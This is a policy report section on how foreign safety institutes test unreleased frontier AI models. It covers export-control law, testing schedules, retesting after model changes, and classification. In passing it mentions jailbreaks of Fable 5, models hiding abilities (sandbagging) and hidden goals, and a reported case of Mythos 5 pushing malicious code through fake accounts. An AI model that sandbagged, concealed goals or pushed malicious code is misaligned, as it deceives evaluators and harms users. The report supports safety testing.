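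The tester can also send the same questions to the public model and compare the answers. This will catch a crude substitution but not a subtle one, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned off, differences in hardware can change an answer. Comparing success rates is no better for finding small changes, because it takes hundreds of attempts to tell two similar rates apart.

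Fingerprints also raise false alarms. Developers often compress a model shortly before launch to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint but may hardly change the model's behaviour. A developer can also make the product more dangerous without changing the weights or the fingerprint, by adding a web browser or removing a filter. The signed record should therefore also cover the standing instructions, the filters and the list of tools.

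The agreement can then specify how much retesting each kind of change requires:

- If the developer only compresses the weights, the tester repeats a sample of the original tests and looks for differences.
- If the developer trains the model further, the tester repeats the tests of dangerous abilities, because even a short round of training can bring out abilities that the model had hidden.
- If the developer changes the filters or the standing instructions, the tester repeats the safeguard tests.
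- If the developer adds tools, the tester repeats the tests in which those tools could help, above all the cyber tests.

All of this takes time, so the agreement should set a date after which the developer may not change the model without telling the tester. A week before launch would be enough for the sample tests but probably not for a full repeat of the cyber tests. If the developer changes the model after that date, the tester's report should give the fingerprint of the version tested and state that the public received a different one.

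## When access by a foreign tester counts as an export

American export law may forbid a foreign tester from testing a model even if the developer and tester have agreed on the level of access and whose machines to use. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover most commercial technology. In June 2026 the department used them to cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. Lawyers dispute whether it had the power to do so, and foreign governments have to plan their tests without knowing the answer.

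### How a lawyer would apply the regulations

The EAR probably cover a model if its developer is American and has not published the weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the regulations apply to everything in the United States and everything of American origin elsewhere, with exceptions that include published information and items that other departments control, such as arms. But the EAR also cover many things that anyone may export freely. BIS puts the items it watches more closely on the Commerce Control List. Everything else the EAR cover is called EAR99, and a company can usually send it to a country such as Britain without a licence.

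In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the list, and in May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule, so a developer should check the current text of the regulations before relying on the repeal. Without the rule, the list has no entry written for weights, though entries for other things, such as cybersecurity software, might still cover a particular model.

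The lawyer then looks at what the tester will receive. Sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including over a network, is an export. Releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and lawyers call this a deemed export. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when someone passes the technology on in speech or writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

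Next, the lawyer checks who will receive it. Foreign persons include foreign governments, foreign companies and anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a British tester with a green card is not a foreign person. The EAR treats a deemed export as going to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a tester born in Iran who later became British counts as British.

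Export rules can also apply within a foreign institute that has an international staff. If AISI lawfully receives controlled technology in London and shows it to a French employee, the EAR treat this as a re-export to France. Exemptions cover permanent staff from countries on a list of close American partners, and other permanent staff who hold a security clearance from the institute's own government. A contractor counts as permanent staff only if they work for the institute full time, long term and exclusively. Many of the outside experts whom testing bodies hire would not qualify, because they also work for universities or developers.

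The lawyer then asks whether the export needs a licence. It may need one because the item is on the list and the destination is restricted, or because of what the recipient might do with it. BIS can also impose the requirement on one company by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. If the export needs a licence, the lawyer finally checks for a licence exception, a standing permission for certain exports.

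### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. AISI must have had Fable 5 before the public did. In a launch-day post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attacks on safeguards, wrote that his team had found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, within hours of getting access and had extended it over two more days.

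A different jailbreak led to the order. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor because weaker models, including a rival's, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government took it far more seriously. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and treats the facts as unresolved.

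On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. That last category included Anthropic's own foreign staff.

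Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The bureau says this section targets Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with two groups of heavily restricted countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for the whole world.

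Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included.

Downing Street spent the weekend asking the White House for a British exemption. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who said there were "security issues to consider". A source close to the president told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected Trump to eventually lift the restriction for everyone instead of exempting particular countries.

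Lutnick first eased the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June, in a second letter that lifted it for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. The approved organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A French engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government could not.

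Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised American agencies, but not foreign institutes, expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help during testing.

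Neither government has said whether AISI kept its access during those 18 days. Britain keeps such details private for commercial and security reasons, according to a ministerial answer of March 2026 on Parallel Parliament. AISI almost certainly lost access to both new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments, and Chatham House described the restrictions as reaching safety institutes outside the United States. Washington refused the exemption, and Anthropic had shut the models down for everyone.

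Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview, the older model that AISI tested in April. AISI may have kept access too, but ENISA's exclusion is a poor sign for foreign bodies generally. Even with access, AISI could not have used the older model to check whether Anthropic's new filter worked, which CAISI was able to test before Fable 5 returned.

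### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Someone in London who uses an American model over a network sends prompts and gets answers without receiving the weights or seeing the model's source code or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither the EAR nor the statute behind them makes this an export. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not one. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, put the remote use of cloud software outside export controls as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when the firm wrote.

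The government would likely reply by pointing to distillation. If a rival can copy what a model can do by training on enough of its answers, officials could say that access gradually hands over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form a computer runs, to the human-readable source code, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. That makes it hard to argue that the possibility of copying turns access into a release.

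That comparison seems sound for an ordinary customer, but a government tester may look more suspicious. A thorough cyber test can use tens of billions of tokens, far more than most customers use, and some of the answers may include the model's raw reasoning. The tester can weaken the argument that its access counts as an export by promising not to train models on the answers, letting the developer monitor traffic volume, and deleting transcripts it no longer needs.

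Rozenshtein considers two narrower theories. The first, which he finds the best fit with the law, is that the weights are the controlled technology. This theory would cover a foreign tester who received a copy of the weights, but not someone who only uses the model through an API. It would also cover foreign staff who handle the weights at Anthropic, including some of the researchers needed to fix its safeguards.

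His second theory is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. An export would then take place whenever such an answer reached a foreign person. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models but did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to make. The essay also treats answers that do not yet exist as potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

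These objections are stronger against a blanket ban than against restricting a foreign tester's access. An ordinary customer of Fable 5 would rarely have received working attack code, because the safeguards would usually have blocked it. A tester using a version with reduced safeguards asks for such code deliberately. If the second theory is right, the most useful part of a cyber test is also the part most likely to need a licence. The developer could reduce the risk by running and grading the test in the United States and sending only scores abroad, but the tester would then have to trust a grader it cannot fully check.

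How often testers will face such orders depends partly on what the government thinks makes a model dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Officials could restrict only models that add to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on the first approach. The second is easier to administer, and it would cover nearly every leading model, including most that a foreign institute would want to test.

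On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department's order had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked about the criteria for granting a licence and who would make the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The following month, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

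A court could have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled and blocked. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute, and that the model and its answers might be "informational materials", which American sanctions law largely protects from government restriction. But Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

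Congress could settle the main question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS express authority over foreign remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress on 30 June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models and users needed a licence. A foreign government should ask for an exemption for official testing while BIS is writing those rules, because one will be much harder to get during a crisis.

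Under the current text, remote use of a model is probably not an export. This would have helped AISI little in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours. Other developers would probably also comply first and argue the law later.

### Exceptions for governments

Licence Exception GOV in the EAR looks suitable for AISI. Under eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an exporter can use it to send most items to an agency of a "cooperating government" for official use on that government's territory. Civilian agencies qualify, and the cooperating governments include Britain, Singapore and Taiwan. An EU body such as the AI Office has a weaker claim, because a civil organisation of several governments qualifies only if every member is a cooperating government. The section names the European Union Aviation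 Safety Agency as one that does not qualify.

The part of Exception GOV for cooperating governments has two limits that matter for AI tests. It excludes certain cybersecurity items, which could be a problem if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that a model skilled at hacking belonged in that category. It was also unavailable under section 744.22, the provision that Lutnick cited in June, because BIS allows only one other part of Exception GOV to override that section.

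The part of the exception that does apply covers exports by or to an American agency, for the agency's own official use or for a programme with a foreign government. CAISI might therefore be able to supply a model to AISI as part of a joint test even when the developer could not. The programme would have to be authorised by law and under the president's control, and it is unclear whether the non-binding memoranda between Britain and the United States would meet these requirements. CAISI would also have to take a real part in the test, because the exception does not apply to an agency that merely passes on an item for a private company.

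Even this route might have failed in June. Lutnick demanded an individual licence and relied on a second legal ground, the interim controls. He could have argued that an exception to section 744.22 did not affect those controls. BIS can also suspend or revoke an exporter's right to use an exception, according to eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*. A government that wants to keep its access under the next order should ask for a clause in the order itself that exempts official testers. The letter of 26 June is a useful model because Lutnick exempted named organisations and certain foreign nationals in a few lines.

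### Applying for a licence

Under the June order, Anthropic rather than the foreign user had to apply for a licence. It had to apply through SNAP-R, the BIS online portal, and mention the letter in the box for additional information. Licences had to be individual, so approval for a test by AISI would not have covered one by ENISA.

The tester should help to prepare the application, since it knows most of the facts that officials will want. The following would be a sensible minimum:

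- the names, employers and nationalities of everyone who will use the model, including contractors
- the version of the model, the level of access and the dates of the test
- where the tester will keep transcripts and any model files, and when it will delete them
- which other agencies will see the results
- what the American government will get from the test, such as early notice of serious flaws.

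The June letter came with no published criteria or deadline for granting licences, so the members of Congress asked about both. The access agreement should therefore require the developer to apply within a few days of learning that it needs a licence, and to tell the tester about any questions or conditions from BIS. If the developer has a fixed launch date, the tester should ask for a lower level of access that does not need a licence while it waits.

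A licence also helps only when the export order is what blocks access. In September the White House kept new models from AISI by asking the companies to withhold them, so there was no licence to apply for.

### Four ways to run the same test

The table shows how the rules would probably apply if AISI tested an unreleased American model, assuming the weights are not on the Commerce Control List.

| Arrangement | Is there an export? | Licence in normal times | Licence under an order like June's |
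|---|---|---|---|
| API access from London | Probably not | Probably not needed | Needed, unless a court rules otherwise |
| A British tester at the developer's office in San Francisco | Only if the visit reveals technology or source code | Probably not needed | Needed to use the model |
| Weights sent to an enclave in Britain | Yes, at the latest when the enclave can decrypt them | Probably not needed | Needed |
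| A test report sent to London | Only if it contains technology | Usually not needed | Probably not needed for scores; possibly for technical detail |

When a tester in London uses an API, the conversations around the test, such as OpenAI's regular meetings with AISI in 2025, may be more clearly an export than the test itself. An engineer can release technology just by explaining how a filter works. Sharing internal activations is also harder to defend than sharing ordinary answers, because activations reveal more about how the model works. None of this needs a licence if the technology is EAR99 and no order is in force. The developer should still keep a record of what it shares, so that it knows what to stop sharing if BIS sends a letter.

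In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned companies that an order could also cover foreign staff who reach a model indirectly, through other software. For AISI, this could include a contractor whose grading program sends requests to the model under test.

Flying a tester to San Francisco does not avoid the rules, because a release to a British citizen there is an export to Britain. It may even make matters worse, because a tester at the developer's office receives the same answers as one in London but may also see internal tools or overhear engineers discussing the model's design. The developer can limit this by giving visitors a separate room and a machine that shows only the test. If an order is in force, an American citizen or green-card holder on AISI's staff could use the model without a licence, but could not pass controlled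 technology to British colleagues.

Lawyers have not settled whether weights are technology or something closer to object code, and the answer matters when a visiting tester handles them in San Francisco. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. If they counted as object code, giving them to a British tester there would not be a deemed export, although sending the same file to London would still be an export.

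Sending the weights to Britain is the clearest case of an export, but encryption complicates it. Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if it is encrypted end to end to an approved standard, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in a country on a list that includes China and Russia. A drive of encrypted weights could therefore be shipped to Britain without counting as an export.

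The developer has to give the enclave the decryption key before the model can run, and under the EAR, passing on a key can need the same permission as passing on the contents. The developer could argue, with good reason, that there has been no release because the enclave hides the weights from everyone in Britain, so no foreign person receives them. But the exemption covers sending, taking and storing encrypted data, and running the model is a further step. A developer should ask BIS whether the exemption covers that step before relying on it.

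The weights would still be subject to the EAR as an American item after they reached AISI. Giving them to another British agency, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, would count as a transfer to a new user. A developer using the exception for cooperating governments should send the weights to AISI by name, because the exception covers items "consigned to" the agency. Weights sent to an enclave rented from a cloud company might not qualify if the paperwork named the company as the recipient.

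A report is usually the easiest thing to send. Information that does not count as technology is outside the EAR, and a table of success rates does not enable anyone to build or use anything. A report that includes working attack code or the design of the developer's filters is riskier to send. AISI can put such material in a separate annex, so that a dispute over the annex does not delay the main findings. If CAISI took part in the test, CAISI may be able to send the annex under the exception for American agencies. Different rules apply to classified reports.

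### Developers in Britain and the EU

A developer based in Britain or the EU needs a licence to export listed software or technology. British law and the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 both count sending it abroad electronically as an export. The authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit issues British licences, and each EU country issues its own under common rules.

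Neither system has a general equivalent of the deemed export. An American official could therefore test a model at a laboratory in Paris with less legal difficulty than a French official would face in San Francisco, at least until the American took technical files home. Companies can also move most dual-use items from one EU country to another without an export licence, so the AI Office in Brussels could receive a French company's model more easily than CAISI could. But the EU rules count making software available online to people outside the EU as an export, and lawyers could argue over whether that includes API access, much as they do in the United States.

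Some models are subject to two countries' export laws. If Google DeepMind develops a model in London and keeps a copy of the weights on American servers, that copy is subject to the EAR. Sending weights from London to CAISI could need a British licence, and sending the American copy to AISI could need an American one. Complying with one country's law does not excuse the company from the other's, and an EU order to provide access would not replace an American licence. The tester should find out where the developer keeps the weights before deciding where to run the model.

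## Scheduling the test when the developer's government wants to go first

A foreign tester needs enough days with a model before launch, even if no export rule blocks access. In September 2026, no export order kept AISI from the newest American models, but the White House wanted American agencies to test them first. AISI missed at least one model, apparently for that reason.

### What the calendar decides

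The developer normally picks the launch date. Before then, the tester has to run its tests, wait for the developer to fix any flaws they reveal, and check the fixes. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but Anthropic needed up to 18 days in June 2026 to get a new filter ready for Fable 5. When a fix takes that long, a tester who reports the flaw three days before launch is in effect asking the developer to postpone.

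Developers also keep changing their models. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's cyber tests in May than the first version had in April. Starting early therefore gives the tester more days, but perhaps with a weaker model than the one released to the public. The safest plan is to start early and reserve the last week for testing the final version.

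Testing can often start early because developers use their models internally before they sell them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that the model had to pass before internal use, and then a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. A foreign tester could ask for access when internal use begins.

### How long testers have had

The public record on scheduling is thin. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. They published their Sonnet findings on 19 November, about four weeks after the model's launch, and their o1 findings on 18 December, about two weeks after launch. The developers presumably received the findings sooner. No clear public figure exists for how many days the institutes had for testing.

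In later cases, the time for testing before launch ranged from none to about three months. AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August, but had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had at least two days with Fable 5, judging by what its staff wrote on launch day. After GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September 2026, the Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested the model "only last week", so AISI was probably still testing it within days of the launch. Of these cases, only the work on OpenAI's safeguards is known to have lasted the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate.

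Launches also come close together. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between 1 and 22 September 2026. If each had come with a 30-day testing window before release, all five windows would have overlapped for nine days in late August. A small institute may have too few staff to test that many models at once, even if each window is long enough.

### The American framework of August 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Under the text on the White House website, the framework would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance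 of new models.

The 30 days are a maximum for the American government's access and don't guarantee anyone else a minimum period. The period ends when the developer's partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not mention foreign governments. If AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", the order places it after the American agencies, though it might still have time to test before a later public launch.

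The White House said in early August that the framework was complete. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, went through the framework with more than ten companies. The fullest account of the meeting is by 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai:

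- Only the companies at the meeting received the details.
- The framework covers closed models. Officials said they would not ask for tests of models with public weights for now.
- The level of cyber ability that brings a model under the framework is secret.
- Three officials lead the work jointly, and no single agency is in charge.
- Those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final.

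More than 25 organisations then asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

A foreign tester cannot read the framework, but the developer may have read it. The tester should ask the developer whether the framework limits who else may use a model during the federal window, and whether the window closes once the agencies finish. It should also ask whether the launch date already allows for the 30 days, which Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider.

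Companies may find it hard to refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, says they have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. In June officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and the company complied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the government must now approve the companies' lists of early partners. The White House says participation is voluntary.

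### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that AISI had not tested the model, although similar American organisations had received access. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the American government to add domestic and international partners.

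ITPro calls this the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. It also says AISI got Mythos 5 "when it first launched in April", but Mythos 5 came out on 9 June with Fable 5, as *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) reported the next day. The model AISI tested in April was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April.

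OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested, two days after Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI access to new models until the United States had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

It is unclear whether AISI had tested the three models of 22 September before their launch. Kelly (2026) counts Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but his headline is more tentative, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can at least test it through an ordinary account, which it could not do with Mythos 5.1.

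A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's test of Astra fits that policy if American agencies had already finished with the model, but nobody has said whether they had. The security argument applied to Astra too, since OpenAI had rated its cyber abilities "Critical". Astra may have been treated differently because it was about to go on general sale, so keeping it from AISI would have gained Washington only a few days.

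British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift", according to the Financial Times. Ruberry describes a fear in Britain that only the US government would review the leading models. The Cabinet Office argued publicly that the risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico and Reuters wrote that the White House "asked", though Butcher calls it an order. Nobody has identified a legal instrument behind it, and the companies could lawfully have refused. But Anthropic had reason to be careful, because the Commerce Department had restricted its exports in June.

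The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, the change lets developers give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The White House did not immediately comment and gave no public reason. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the reversal may have been part of a broader change of mind about AI safety. The reports don't say whether American agencies still go first. Sharing a model with AISI "before release" could also mean as little as a day before launch.

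No public source clearly confirms that AISI tested the models released in November and December. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI had results on some models newer than Mythos 5 by late October, but AISI may have tested them after release. At least one outside group, METR, examined Mythos 5.2, since Anthropic's system card for that model includes a METR report (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

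### Four orders of testing

| Order | Main advantage | Main drawback for the foreign tester |
|---|---|---|
| Home government first | The foreign tester gets a version closer to the final one, perhaps with some flaws already fixed | It gets whatever days are left |
| In parallel | Both governments get the whole window | It may duplicate the other team's work, and the developer may have too few engineers to help both |
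| Jointly | The two institutes can divide the work | Either government can call it off, and the developer must agree to shared results |
| Foreign testing only after release | The developer faces no delay | It cannot influence the launch, and may never get a model meant only for selected partners |

The US government has a serious reason to test first, because its agencies can then fix flaws in American systems before anyone else knows about them. But British hospitals use much of the same software as American ones. Waiting does Britain little harm if the Americans report each flaw to the software's maker, since the fix then protects both countries. If they keep some flaws secret, however, Britain remains exposed to attackers who find them independently. The June order also creates a clearinghouse to distribute fixes, and a foreign government that agrees to wait should ask for a place in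 it.

Waiting until after release is a bigger disadvantage when models improve faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, the best models' cyber abilities would grow by more than half in three months, the time ENISA waited for Mythos 5. By the time ENISA confirmed that it had the model, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1.

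Parallel testing is a better default than joint testing, because the foreign tester can finish even if the other team is late or stops cooperating. A joint test is probably the best use of scarce experts, and the institutes have done it before, but it depends on the same political goodwill that failed in September.

### A 30-day window with the first 20 days gone

Suppose the developer has a finished model on day 1 and launches it at the end of day 30. The foreign tester needs one day to check its account and the model's settings, and the last three days are for the report, simple repairs and a check that the repairs work. If the tester has access for all 30 days, it can spend 26 of them testing. If the home government takes the first 20 days, the foreign tester has only six days for testing. Its access falls by two-thirds but its testing time falls by more than three-quarters, because the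 other tasks still take four days.

The cyber figures below are based on the usage limit from the earlier example, one million tokens a minute with 100 million tokens for each attempt. The other durations are rough guesses.

| Test | Days needed | With 26 days | With 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at a long cyber simulation, including a review of the transcripts | 2 | Fits | Fits |
| Quick attack on the safeguards | 3 | Fits | Fits |
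| Automated question sets | 4 | Fits | Fits |
| Fine-tuning a copy and testing it | 8 | Fits | Does not fit |
| Building and checking probes for hidden goals | 15 | Fits | Does not fit |
| Thorough search for weaknesses in the safeguards | 20 | Fits | Does not fit |
| 299 attempts at the cyber simulation | 21 | Fits | Does not fit |
| Study of how well people do a task with and without the model | 40 | Does not fit | Does not fit |

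The six-day tester can still find obvious dangers but can rule out very little. It has time for at most 86 attempts at the cyber simulation, if it uses its whole allowance on them. If all 86 fail, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 3.4%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 300 similar companies could expect about ten successes. The tester also has to drop fine-tuning, which provides the best check for sandbagging.

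A late change to the model makes this worse. If the developer supplies a new version on the morning of day 25, a tester who started on day 1 has most of its results and can spend three days repeating a sample of its tests. A tester who started on day 21 has only three days of results, all from the old version, and must choose between repeating those tests and finishing the rest.

The American reason for going first concerns cyberattacks, so it doesn't justify delaying tests of biological knowledge or hidden goals. The developer could give the foreign tester a version on day 1 with the cyber protections on and the others off, then switch off the cyber protections on day 21. OpenAI has already given AISI the means to switch off individual protections. Under this plan, every test in the table that fits into 26 days would still fit, except the 299 cyber attempts and the cyber part of the safeguards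 search. The US government might object that skilled testers could get past the cyber protections before day 21. To address this, the tester can let the developer monitor its account for cyber requests until then.

The access agreement should also cover overruns. If the home government needs 25 days instead of 20, the foreign tester in the first example has one day left for testing. The agreement could give the tester an extra day for each day it loses, even if that delays the launch. A developer with a rival about to launch will resist that. The tester could then accept a fixed launch date in return for keeping its reduced-safeguard version for several weeks afterwards. Its report should list the tests it had not finished by launch.

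## Classified tests, classified findings and security clearances

Governments may keep a test's most important questions or its results secret, even from a foreign tester who has an account, a licence and enough time. The place where the model runs can be secret too. The tester should find out which of these secrets is blocking the work, because the remedies differ.

Test questions are usually secret when their correct answers are. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, testers have to compare its answer with how such weapons work, and most of that knowledge is classified. Even without the answer, a reader could infer from a question about one step in a production process that the step is difficult, or that an intelligence agency has seen someone attempt it. Much of the relevant biology is published in scientific journals, but what governments know about past weapons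 programmes and current suspects is not. In a cyber test, the secret may be a software flaw that an intelligence agency has found and not reported.

Classified test questions may not leave the protected network, so the model has to run inside that network, either on government machines or in a part of a commercial cloud that the government has approved for classified work.

The results of a test can be secret even when its questions and location are not. For example, a tester in an ordinary office could give a model a published mathematical problem and discover that the model can break a code that banks rely on.

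CAISI's agreements of May 2026 mainly concern where models are tested. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments". The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports only that the agreements allow this, which is closer to NIST's own wording. Nobody has published how many of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations took place in such an environment, at what classification level, or whether the developers could read the results.

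### Who can make information secret

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the general American rules for classification. An official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons of mass destruction or code-breaking, and the official must be able to describe the damage a leak would do.

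A developer that trained a model with its own money owns the weights, so officials cannot classify them just because the model is dangerous. They have to use other means, such as the export order of June 2026 or a request. But CAISI's test results belong to the government, which can classify them even while the model is on public sale. A company can also bring its own work under the order by doing research for an agency. A developer therefore has reason to check whether its agreement with CAISI describes joint research as work for the government.

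Information about nuclear weapons, by contrast, is restricted without an official having to classify it first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the definition has no exception for private work. Courts have not settled whether the government can enforce this against someone who worked from public sources. In 1979 the government won a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, before the appeal court had ruled.

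A model that pieces together a nuclear weapon design from open literature might therefore produce Restricted Data as soon as it answers. If the person asking is in London, the American company may have unintentionally sent nuclear secrets abroad. There is no known case of this, but a foreign tester should leave nuclear weapon design out of ordinary API tests until its own nuclear authorities have talked to the American ones.

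Government policy sets Britain's classification rules, and the person who creates a document normally decides its level. AISI staff can therefore mark their own transcripts SECRET, while an American official needs specific authority to classify something new. The British policy does not cover a developer's private research unless the developer has agreed to it in a contract.

| British level | American level | Damage from a leak, under the American order | Usual British vetting |
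|---|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave | Developed Vetting |
| SECRET | SECRET | Serious | Security Check |
| None since 2014; generally protected as SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL | Some | Security Check |
| OFFICIAL, with an extra marking, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | None; the nearest is "controlled unclassified information" | Not applicable | Baseline checks on identity and background |

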